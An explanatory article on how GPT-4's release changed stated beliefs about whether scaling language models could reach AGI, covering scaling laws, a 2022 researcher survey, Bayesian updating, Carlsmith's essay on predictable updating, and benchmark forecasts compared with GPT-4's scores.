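# How GPT-4 changed stated beliefs that scaling language models could reach AGI

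## What GPT-4 was, and what researchers had believed about scaling

GPT-4 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. In the months around the release, several well-known researchers and forecasters said publicly that they now expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) much sooner than before. AGI here means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ, and a predicted date may hold under one definition but not another. Public discussion often merged this expectation with the belief that developers can reach AGI by building larger versions of existing systems, without any new invention. But GPT-4 continued a series of similar systems that OpenAI had begun in 2018, and by 2023 both believers and doubters had taken positions. Whether GPT-4 changed minds because of its abilities or because people had not expected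 it depends partly on those positions and on which system each person saw first.

### What a language model does

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) After "She put the kettle on to make some", a good model assigns a high probability to "tea", a lower one to "coffee" and almost none to "gravel". To write, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than from rules written by developers. Developers train the network on a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the words that actually came next.

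Predicting text is a narrow exercise, and the usual explanation for why it produces broad abilities is that much of what people know appears in what they write. A model predicts a sentence about chemistry better if its parameters encode some chemistry. The blogger Robert_AIZI (2023) put it more simply in *GPT-4*, writing that answering a factual question is a way of completing a text.

OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict the next word, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training shifts it towards the answers they prefer. The second stage makes a model easier to use, but the model's knowledge seems to come from the first. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributed the model's exam results mainly to the first stage, because the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions with and without the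 human feedback.

### What grows when a model is scaled

Scaling a model means increasing its number of parameters, the amount of text it trains on and the computing power used in training, while keeping the basic method the same. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how scaling affects a model's performance. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and recorded each model's loss. The loss is the average, over a test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39, so a lower loss means better predictions.

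When neither data nor computing power was the bottleneck, the loss followed a simple formula:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, and N_c is a constant that the researchers fitted to their results. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95), and a hundredfold increase lowers it by about 30 percent. Similar formulas, with different exponents, relate the loss to data and computing power. The network's internal proportions hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. These results were for the Transformer, the network design that the GPT models use.

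A formula of this kind, called a scaling law, can be read as encouraging or discouraging. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) emphasizes the diminishing returns, since each doubling of model or data takes only a few percent off the loss. But the improvement was steady over a very wide range, and a company can pay for more doublings. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend breaking, although they noted that it must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. The formula does not predict the loss at which a model will be able to do arithmetic, plan, or detect its own mistakes. Much of the later disagreement is about how predicting text well relates to having such abilities.

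### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI tested the idea at large scale within months. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of training text, compared with 1.5 billion and 40 gigabytes for its predecessor, GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described the method as close to GPT-2's, with a fairly straightforward increase in size, data and length of training. The notable result was few-shot learning, in which a user put some examples of a new task (typically 10 to 100) into the text and the model continued the pattern with no change to its parameters. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent correctly with no examples and 71.2 percent with several. Across many tasks, examples helped larger models more. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

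*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that the model's abilities came merely from scaling, and that several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. The order of later events matters because a change of mind can only be credited to a system that the person had already seen or read about.

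| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |
| Early 2022 | OpenAI finishes training a model in the GPT-3.5 series |
| April 2022 | Google publishes PaLM, a very large language model |
| June 2022 | Google publishes Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on mathematics and science |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and begins to recruit outside testers |
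| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public |
| February 2023 | Microsoft begins to roll out a chatbot in its search engine, Bing |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; the public learns that Bing's chatbot already runs on it |

The launch of ChatGPT is the event most easily confused with the release of GPT-4. ChatGPT launched on an older model, which OpenAI (2022) described as a fine-tuned member of the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI had not announced that series beforehand, as AIwire (2022) reported the following week, so people who had last looked at GPT-3 saw more than two years of progress at once, in a product that was free and easy to use. Anyone who revised a forecast in December 2022 was responding to ChatGPT and not to GPT-4, unless they were among the few with early access. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts examine GPT-4 before its release, starting in August 2022.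 People who used Bing's chatbot in February 2023 were also judging GPT-4, but without being told so.

OpenAI compared GPT-4 with earlier systems on seven standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). On six of them, the best earlier score by a language model from outside OpenAI, given at most a few examples, came from Google's PaLM or a model derived from it. Some of the progress that the public credited to GPT-4 had therefore appeared in print a year earlier. But few people outside Google could try those models, so most could only read the scores and not test the models with their own questions.

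OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4 itself. It is a Transformer-style model that accepts text and images and produces text. Its training data came from public sources and licensed material, nearly all of it from before September 2021. OpenAI published test results, including a score around the top 10 percent of human candidates on a simulated bar exam. It also listed weaknesses, such as invented facts, simple reasoning errors and an inability to learn from experience. It withheld the number of parameters, the hardware, the computing power, how the dataset was built and the details of the training method, citing competition and safety.

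Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore tell how much of the improvement over GPT-3 came from size and how much from better methods or data. OpenAI did report that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss by fitting a curve to the losses of much smaller models. But those models used the same methods as GPT-4, so the accurate prediction doesn't show whether the methods had changed since 2020.

### Two beliefs that are easily merged

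"Scaling suffices" means that existing methods, with enough parameters, data and computing power, would reach AGI without a new fundamental idea. This is a separate claim from "AGI is near", which is about timing.

Whether scaling language models is enough to reach AGI is a separate question from when AGI will arrive, as two imaginary researchers in 2020 illustrate. Anna thinks that language models lack something essential, perhaps a lasting memory, but she expects some laboratory to supply it within a few years, so she dates AGI to 2030. Ben thinks scaling suffices, but he expects AGI to take a billion times the computing power of GPT-3. If the computing power that a developer can afford grows tenfold every decade, that will take ninety years, until 2110. A powerful new model whose makers do not explain how they built it might reasonably lead both researchers to expect AGI sooner, but it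 gives Anna much less reason to change her mind about whether scaling suffices.

### The scaling hypothesis before GPT-4

The best-known case for scaling came from outside the laboratories, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* by the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020). He described it as an old idea from early neural-network research that GPT-3 had made hard to ignore. He argued that intelligence results when simple units and simple learning algorithms are trained on enough varied experience, at a scale that had so far been out of reach. With more computing power, networks become more intelligent and develop abilities that researchers believed to require elaborate designs, without anyone designing them. His main evidence was few-shot learning, because nobody had built it into GPT-3.

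Branwen also proposed a mechanism. Early in training, a network can most easily predict text by memorising fragments and surface patterns. For example, a small network trained on a small body of text can predict sums well enough by storing a list of examples. Text from the whole internet contains far too many sums to store, so the list keeps growing while its predictions stay poor. At some point, a procedure that really adds becomes the more efficient way to predict, and the network learns it. He argued that the same pressure, applied across thousands of kinds of text, produces more general procedures, including ones for learning a new task from examples. This was conjecture, and he acknowledged that researchers still heavily debated why large networks generalise so well.

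Branwen's evidence was stronger on the trend than on the mechanism. He had expected the curves to begin to bend by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 passed that point without a visible bend. He also thought further growth was affordable, citing an estimate of around $5 million for training GPT-3, a large sum for a university group but a small one for a government. But *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives no method for predicting which ability will appear at which loss, and Branwen conceded that the hypothesis was hard to prove in advance. He also gave no date for AGI, writing that it would depend on investment and on the growth of computing power.

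Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), he judged that the scaling curves had still not bent. He expected growth in parameters to pause, because DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model had shown that developers were training their largest models on too little text. He also accepted that scaling might finally disappoint over the next two years. One risk he listed was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which could damage chip factories, set chip progress back several years and invalidate forecasts of AGI in 2029. This is a real example of Ben's position, since a war would change the date without being evidence against the hypothesis.

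Branwen predicted that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. This proved wrong within a year, and in later notes he called it his most important error, since the success of ChatGPT had pushed the companies to provide that access. GPT-4 surprised him far less. In a comment under Robert_AIZI's post, he wrote that GPT-4, as described, looked much like the obvious follow-up one might have predicted in May 2020, and not like three years of work by researchers he respected. He could not tell whether OpenAI was withholding details of a major advance or of a failed project.

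### The view that new ideas were needed

Most researchers did not share Branwen's view. Many held that a system has to represent the structure of grammar and meaning explicitly, or that a learning system needs strong built-in assumptions (inductive biases) of the kind that experts design. GPT-3's failures and the modest return on each doubling gave them some support. The computer scientist Richard Sutton had argued against such views in 2019. His "bitter lesson" was that, in the long run, general methods that exploit computing power beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.

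Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) measured how opinion divided shortly before GPT-4. In May and June 2022, after PaLM's release and half a year before ChatGPT's, they surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the analysis covers the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in roughly the preceding three years. They made up about 5 percent of everyone who met that condition. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement on a four-point scale with no neutral option, then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

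One statement in the survey claimed that scaling up established techniques, with the computing power and data that might become available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Only 17 percent of respondents agreed, although respondents had guessed, on average, that 47 percent would. This was the largest gap between actual and predicted agreement in the survey. Half of the respondents thought explicit linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important problems, and 51 percent thought the same of expert-designed biases.

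The sample was imperfect. Americans made up 58 percent of it but only 35 percent of the field's professional association, nearly three quarters of respondents worked in universities, and 37 percent had heard of the survey through Twitter. Only a very large bias could have reduced a majority to 17 percent, but the wording calls for more caution. A respondent who could think of one exception to "practically any important problem" had grounds to disagree. The statement also concerns NLP, not AGI, and its time frame is the whole century.

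In the same survey 57 percent agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward AGI, a term that Michael and colleagues deliberately left undefined. Even if everyone in the 17 percent was among them, some 40 percent of respondents saw real progress toward AGI and did not think scaling would be enough even for language. (The figure is approximate, because the percentages leave out people who took no side.)

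The overestimate fits a complaint Branwen had made that same May. He wrote that scaling was still a minority position, but that many of its opponents had convinced themselves they were the powerless minority.

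## How much a new model should change a belief

Most of the language specialists who answered the 2022 survey doubted that scaling would be enough even for language. GPT-4 appeared less than a year later, and anyone who shared that doubt had to decide how much of it to keep. Under the standard method in probability theory, the answer depends on what a person expected before the release, so the same model can give one person a better reason to change their mind than another.

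### Bayes' rule

Let S be the claim that scaling suffices, and let G be the event that some developer has a model as good as GPT-4 by March 2023. P(S) is the probability that a person gives S before learning of G (the prior). P(S given G) is the probability they should give it afterwards (the posterior). Bayes' rule connects them:

P(S given G) = P(G given S) × P(S) / P(G)

In words, take the old probability, multiply it by the probability of the event if the claim is true, and divide by the probability of the event overall. The overall probability combines the case where S is true with the case where it is false:

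P(G) = P(G given S) × P(S) + P(G given not S) × P(not S)

Nate Soares's *Bayes' rule* (2016) gives an equivalent form that is easier to use, in which the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is P(G given S) divided by P(G given not S), or how much more probable the event G is if the claim S is true than if it is false.

Suppose that three observers each start with a 20 percent probability for S, or odds of 1 to 4. Observer A gave a model as good as GPT-4 (G) a probability of 0.6 if scaling suffices and 0.3 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 4 and the probability of S rises to 33 percent. Observer B expected much slower progress and gave G probabilities of only 0.1 and 0.05. The ratio is again 2, so B also ends at 33 percent. Observer C expected such a model either way, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and ends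 at 22 percent. The table adds an observer D, who gave G the same low probability whether or not S is true.

| Observer | P(G given S) | P(G given not S) | Likelihood ratio | P(G) | Belief in S after G | Belief in S had G not happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 36% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 6% | 33.3% | 19.1% |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 82% | 22.0% | 11.1% |
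| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 5% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

### Surprise and the strength of evidence

B considered GPT-4 six times less probable than A did, yet both should change their beliefs by the same factor. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* makes the same point with diagnostic tests. Suppose one test detects 90 percent of sick people and wrongly flags 30 percent of healthy people, while another detects 60 percent and wrongly flags 20 percent. A positive result is equally strong evidence of illness from either test, because in each case a sick person is three times as likely as a healthy person to test positive.

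Observer D was the most surprised of the four, but she should not change her belief about whether scaling suffices. She might think that the quality of a model in 2023 would depend mainly on how much a company was willing to spend, and that this spending is unrelated to whether scaling suffices. She could still reasonably expect AGI sooner, because the same event can have one likelihood ratio for "AGI is near" and another for "scaling suffices".

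Ballivian (2014), in *Probability and Surprising Events*, quotes the philosopher Paul Horwich's view that a theory earns particularly strong support when its surprising predictions come true. If a theory firmly predicts an event, P(G given S) is close to 1 and the posterior is roughly P(S) divided by P(G), so the theory gains more when the event was less expected. But the scaling hypothesis, as Branwen stated it, made no firm prediction for March 2023, so someone could believe it and still be as surprised by GPT-4 as observer B was.

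A limit on how far anyone can move follows from the same formula. Since P(G given S) cannot be greater than 1,

P(S given G) ≤ P(S) / P(G)

Observer C's belief can rise to at most 0.20 / 0.82, or about 24 percent, whatever the likelihood ratio, as long as she maintains that she was 82 percent sure such a model would exist. To go from 20 percent to 40, she must have given G a probability of at most one half, and to reach 80 percent, at most one quarter. A large rise therefore requires surprise, but D's case shows that surprise alone is not enough. The likelihood ratio determines how far toward the limit a person's belief should rise.

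A change in percentage points is a poor guide to how strong someone found the evidence. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises a probability of 1 percent to 2 percent, 20 to 33, 50 to 67, and 90 to 95. For this reason, Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* recommends using the likelihood ratio, which it calls the "Bayes factor", rather than how many times larger a person's probability becomes.

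These probabilities are invented, and a real observer would struggle to estimate them. P(G given S) depends on how quickly developers would spend money and gather data, and on whether scaling works. The ratio also depends on how much of GPT-4's improvement came from size and how much from new methods, which OpenAI did not disclose.

### Carlsmith's account of his own reaction

Eight weeks after GPT-4's release, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) wrote in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that many people, himself included, become much more worried about AI after trying a new model. They include some who had expected the model to be about that good. His percentages are for existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning a permanent disaster for humanity caused by AI systems with goals that people did not intend. They are not estimates of when AGI will arrive or whether scaling suffices,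 but his reasoning applies to any belief.

Carlsmith already knew about scaling laws. He did not think that language models learned only shallow patterns, and he had no particular reason to expect the scaling trends to change. He wrote that, given his explicit beliefs, the latest models were not very surprising, nor should they have been. But when he first used one, he had a strong gut reaction that the technology was real after all. Similarly, in April 2023, seeing a paper in which 25 artificial characters lived in a simulated town made him more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself. Yet he would already have given a very high probability to someone running such an experiment, and a friend had predicted it to him months earlier.

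His explanation of what goes wrong starts from a rule that *Conservation of Expected Evidence* sets out. The average of a person's possible future probabilities, each weighted by how likely they think it is, must equal their present probability. Observer A satisfies this rule, since she had a 36 percent chance of moving to 33.3 percent and a 64 percent chance of moving to 12.5 percent, which average to 20. Carlsmith infers that nobody should give more than a 1/x chance to their probability rising x-fold, which means at most 50 percent for a doubling and 10 percent for a tenfold rise. If the chance were higher, those outcomes alone would push the average above the present probability, even if every other outcome took it to zero. For a single event, this is the same limit that applied to observer C. Falls have no equivalent limit, so someone at 20 percent can consistently see a 75 percent chance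 of dropping to 10, provided that the other 25 percent takes them to 50.

Carlsmith illustrates the mistake with GPT-6, which in 2023 was an imaginary future model. Suppose a person is 80 percent sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the probability of catastrophe at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it is not. Their probability of catastrophe today should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42 percent. But while GPT-6 is still far away, they may guess only 20 percent for catastrophe if it is scary smart, which gives 18 percent overall. When the model arrives and is scary smart, they jump to 50 percent. Seeing something they already thought 80 percent likely should have raised their probability from 18 percent to 22.5 percent at most.

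He shows the inconsistency with a bet (ignoring the difficulty of collecting on it). The person agrees to sell a ticket for $30, but only if GPT-6 is scary smart. The ticket pays $100 if catastrophe happens, and they expect to value it at $20 when they sell it. Once GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, they value the ticket at $50 and have to sell it at a loss.

Carlsmith thought he had made this error himself. In a 2021 report he gave a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 percent chance that the relevant advanced systems would be developed, which implied a risk of about 8 percent if they were built. When he imagined facing such systems, he expected to be more frightened than that. A comparison like this can show that two estimates are inconsistent, but not which one to correct. Soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate of catastrophe. He doubted that new evidence justified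 the whole change and thought he may just have been wrong before. In such cases he would rather admit the mistake than keep a new estimate low for the sake of consistency.

### When updates in one direction are reasonable

A person can still predict the direction in which their belief will probably move. In the GPT-6 example, someone at 42 percent has an 80 percent chance of going up by 8 points and a 20 percent chance of going down by 32. Carlsmith gives another example, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, of a passenger on a river boat. The passenger thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10 percent chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so after one mile. The passenger's risk of death is 8 percent now and will probably rise to 10 percent when no sign appears, although the passenger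 still expects to survive.

A belief about scaling can work in the same way. Someone might give S a 20 percent chance and think there is a 30 percent chance that progress will stall by 2023, which would rule S out. If progress continues, they should raise their probability of S to 20/70, or about 29 percent, and they could have predicted that this rise was more likely than not. The averaging rule applies to a probability, such as that of "AGI by 2040", but not to a median year. Someone who thinks AGI has the same small chance of arriving each year will move their median a year later with every year that passes without it.

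In the comments on the essay, basil.halperin objected that predictable updating is not necessarily irrational. A rational learner can take a very long time to understand a process, especially if its long-run behaviour changes slowly, and may revise in the same direction many times. He pointed to research in economics. In *Learning about the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) examined professional forecasts of interest rates and official American forecasts of economic growth. The errors in these forecasts follow patterns that seem to indicate irrationality, but the paper showed that forecasters who follow Bayes' rule without knowing the true model of the economy can produce the same patterns. In slides from 2022, Farmer and colleagues also cited earlier work warning that errors that look predictable in hindsight need not have been obvious at the time. The analyst who finds the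 pattern has years of data that the forecaster lacked.

Someone who brought their date for AGI forward after GPT-3, again after PaLM and again after GPT-4 may have been learning about a single trend whose speed nobody knew, so three revisions in a row do not prove that they ignored evidence. But a person who was already confident that GPT-4 would be as good as it was still cannot justify a large change by its arrival alone.

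### Other reasons for moving

A person could have changed their mind in March 2023 even if GPT-4 itself was not strong evidence. Someone who had not followed the field since GPT-3 could reasonably have changed their mind a great deal, but much of the evidence for doing so was older than GPT-4. Vividness can also change a person's mind without adding information, as in Carlsmith's gut reaction. He quotes Grace's comparison with people in 1935, for whom the Second World War was abstract only because it had not happened yet.

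Carlsmith accepts that other people's alarm, such as worried experts signing letters or leaving their jobs, can also be real evidence if nobody expected it. But he asks skeptics who were waiting for such signs how unlikely they had thought those signs were. Statements by prominent researchers, such as the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are also not independent if the same models prompted them. Anyone who counts GPT-4 and then adds each expert's reaction to it in full is counting some of the evidence more than once.

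A serious counterargument is that using a model provides information that reports and benchmark scores do not. A model may score highly because it saw similar questions in training, but a user can invent a new question, change one detail and check whether the answer changes correctly. Suppose observer C, who assigns S a probability of 22 percent after G, tries this and the model succeeds. If she thought success had a probability of 0.6 if S is true and 0.2 if it is false, she should move to 46 percent, even though she had expected the benchmark scores.

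Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a related argument in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted that April. Brockman recommended early and frequent contact with reality to avoid unnoticed prediction errors. He was defending the gradual release of AI systems, and his company sold access to them, so he had a commercial interest in the argument.

Carlsmith also tends to trust his reactions up close, because he will have more data by then and because some ideas are hard to grasp from a distance. He admits that this is a judgement call. For example, someone afraid of flying will think a crash more likely once on board, but should not adopt that estimate in advance. People can also react too little, since a machine that does something once thought remarkable soon seems ordinary. Chatbots call for extra caution because developers train them to give answers that people prefer,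 which may make them seem more capable than they are.

One way to tell whether using a model gave someone new information or just a vivid impression is to ask what they observed that the published results had not already led them to expect. This is easier for people who wrote down their expectations beforehand. After reading Carlsmith's essay, one reader did this in *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, listing forecasts for roughly the next year and how they should change their views if the forecasts failed. For GPT-4, the useful records are the forecasts people made before seeing it.

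## Forecasts made before GPT-4, and how its results compared

Most numerical forecasts made before GPT-4 are about two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Random guessing scores 25 percent, GPT-3 scored 44 percent in 2020, and specialists in each subject would score about 90. MATH contains problems from American high-school competitions, and the model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one. When MATH came out in January 2021, the best model scored about 7 percent. Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that the benchmark's makers thought substantial progress would need better algorithms and not just scale.

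### The contest of 2021

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score anyone would report on each of a set of benchmarks by June 2022. Ajeya Cotra, a grantmaker at the foundation that funded the contest, described the outcome in Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023). On MMLU the forecasters expected 57 percent, and DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.5. On MATH they expected about 13 percent and thought a score above 20 extremely unlikely, but Google's Minerva scored 50.3 percent in a paper published one day before the deadline. Steinhardt would have done worse than the forecasters, whose prediction of 52 percent on MATH by 2025 had astonished him in 2021. He wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have included 50.

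The forecasters had some excuse, since prizes averaged about $20 per question for each participant and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a forecast without that limit. Minerva's score in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of what Samotsvety expected for 2026.

MATH may also have been easier than its reputation suggested. A commenter on Cotra's post who had looked through the problems said that many needed only routine calculation. The students who scored between 40 and 90 percent on a sample of the problems worked by hand and had one hour for 20 problems.

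Better methods contributed at least as much as size to Minerva's surprisingly high score. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) lists several sources of the improvement. Google gave PaLM further training on technical text and prompted it to write out its working before answering. It also had the model solve each problem many times and took the most common answer. Taking the most common answer added almost 17 points, while making the model 8.7 times larger added only 7. Minerva's score was therefore not proof that scaling suffices. The benchmark's makers had been partly right that better methods were needed, although they were wrong about how long progress would take.

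### Forecasts for 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group predicting the best scores of June 2023. For MMLU he started from Chinchilla's 67.5 percent. Minerva was much better than Chinchilla on the scientific third of the questions, so he calculated that a model with the strengths of both would score 74.2 percent. The record had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. At three quarters of that pace, it would gain 10.8 points in a year, going from 74.2 to 85 percent. He also added up known improvements that nobody had yet applied, which gave about 79 percent.

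He also allowed for the chance that no record-setting language model would appear. Such models had come out at a rate of about 1.7 a year. If they arrive at random, the probability of a year without one is e^−1.7, or 18 percent. His final forecast had a median score of 82 percent, with a one in four chance of 89 percent or more. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, which was at the 66th percentile of this forecast. The best MATH score came from a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics, and was at the 41st percentile of his MATH forecast.

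| Forecaster | Benchmark | Date of forecast | Forecast for June 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | MMLU | July 2022 | 82% | 86.4% |
| Hypermind | MMLU | July 2022 | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Steinhardt | MATH | July 2022 | 73% | 69.6% |
| Hypermind | MATH | July 2022 | 64.1% | 69.6% |

Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, also came close, with a median forecast of 83 percent on MMLU, according to a later comment on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. Hypermind's median was lower than the 74.2 percent that Steinhardt had calculated from models that already existed, and he said at the time that Hypermind's median was too low. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 the following month, so the model was nearly complete when these forecasts were made.

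In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also held in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts) made predictions about both benchmarks and tried to persuade one another. The predictions were for 2024 and 2030, so GPT-4's results could not settle them. But Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence that Steinhardt thought the experts had done reasonably well and the superforecasters had again underestimated progress. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55 percent. Minerva reached 50 percent at about the time of that round.

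Both groups also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, whereas Cotra thought the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. Forecasters who underestimate spending will underestimate what future models can do, even if they correctly judge what a given amount of computing power can achieve.

### Milestones that researchers placed years away

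Researchers did much worse when a survey asked them about particular skills. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded two surveys by the research group AI Impacts, which had asked AI researchers in 2016 and in the summer of 2022 when machines would reach 32 milestones. Judges decided that ChatGPT, released about three months after the second survey ended, met five of them. The respondents' median estimates for these five had ranged from four to ten years. They had expected it to take ten years for machines to give good answers to questions with no definite correct answer, and nine years for them to explain a computer's choice of moves in a game.

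However, the same respondents gave future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached. They expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although the judges agreed that one had appeared in 2019. They expected AI to write code for a simple sorting algorithm in 2025, although it had done so in 2021. Alexander suspected that many people name a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. In the six years between the two surveys, the date for the median milestone moved back by three years.

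These errors are weak evidence that ChatGPT contradicted the researchers' considered views, because many of them seem not to have had any. Most worked on other parts of AI, and the survey asked them about a long list of skills without asking how they thought progress happens. ChatGPT had also reached the five milestones before GPT-4 came out, so a respondent who was following the news had already been surprised by then.

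### From computing power to an exam score

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, Stephen McAleese tried to predict its performance from published research alone (*GPT-4 Predictions*, McAleese 2023). He first estimated its training compute, assuming that OpenAI would run 2,000 to 15,000 Nvidia A100 chips for one to six months, at 160 trillion operations per second each. His median estimate was 5.63 × 10^24 operations, about 18 times what OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

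The second step was to divide this computing power between a larger model and more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla research had found that developers should increase the two together, and that GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it had learned from. McAleese settled on 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3, and 4 trillion tokens, about 13 times as many. He then put both numbers into DeepMind's formula for the loss, the measure of prediction error in which lower is better:

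L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00 for GPT-3 and 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.12 = 1.87 for McAleese's GPT-4, and the whole improvement comes from the additional text.

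Finally, McAleese converted the loss into an MMLU score. He plotted the scores of five earlier models against their calculated losses and fitted a straight line. On that line, the score rises about 2 points for each 0.01 drop in loss. For a loss of 1.87, the line gave a score of 78.9 percent, or 79.4 percent in his later account.

The step from loss to MMLU score was the least secure part of the method. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher have almost the same calculated loss (2.00 and 1.99), but GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU and Gopher scored 60.0. Something the formula leaves out, perhaps the quality of the training text, must account for the 16-point gap. The line also reaches 100 percent at a loss of about 1.77, above the minimum of 1.69, so the relationship can't stay linear all the way to the minimum.

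GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU. McAleese's *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* (2023) suggested that he might have gone wrong by ignoring advances in algorithms. But it also cited the research group Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.2 × 10^25 operations, about four times his own figure, and this difference alone could explain the error. A table in his original post pairs 1.9 × 10^25 operations with 280 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens. With those numbers, the formula gives a loss of 1.83, and the same straight line gives an MMLU score of about 87 percent.

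That agreement may be partly luck, since the line is based on only five models. Epoch AI also had to estimate the computing power, and if it based that estimate on GPT-4's scores, the argument is circular. McAleese's claim to have predicted the loss fairly well has a similar problem. OpenAI published GPT-4's loss only on its own computer code, so he used his line to work backwards from the MMLU score to a "true" loss of 1.85. Still, his forecast seems to have been wrong mainly about how much OpenAI would spend. Like observer D, who thought that spending would largely determine a model's quality in 2023, he could have been surprised by GPT-4 without learning much about whether scaling is enough.

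Readers disagreed about whether McAleese's prediction of 79.4 percent was close to GPT-4's score of 86.4 percent. McAleese divided the 7-point difference by the true score and called it an error of 8.1 percent. A commenter objected that scores near the top of a scale should be compared by their mistakes. McAleese had predicted that GPT-4 would get 20.6 percent of the questions wrong, about one and a half times the actual 13.6 percent. Another reader compared this to air travel, where safe-landing rates of 99 percent and 99.99999 percent differ by less than one point, but the first would mean dozens of crashes every hour.

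McAleese answered that he had started from GPT-3's 43.9 percent and that nobody could be sure beforehand that GPT-4 would come near 100. The starting point greatly affects how accurate his forecast looks. The score rose 42.5 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and he predicted 35.5 of them. But a version of PaLM had already reached 75.2 percent by the time he wrote. The record rose another 11.2 points from there, and he predicted 4.2 of them, little more than a third.

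### What GPT-4 scored

OpenAI compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and with the best earlier result from any system, including those that researchers had trained or built specially for one benchmark.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 86.4% | 70.0% | 75.2% |
| HellaSwag | Common sense about everyday events | 95.3% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
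| ARC | Grade-school science | 96.3% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 87.5% | 81.6% | 85.1% |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs in Python | 67.0% | 48.1% | 65.8% |
| DROP | Reading comprehension and arithmetic | 80.9 | 64.1 | 88.4 |
| GSM-8K | Grade-school mathematics | 92.0% | 57.1% | 87.3% |

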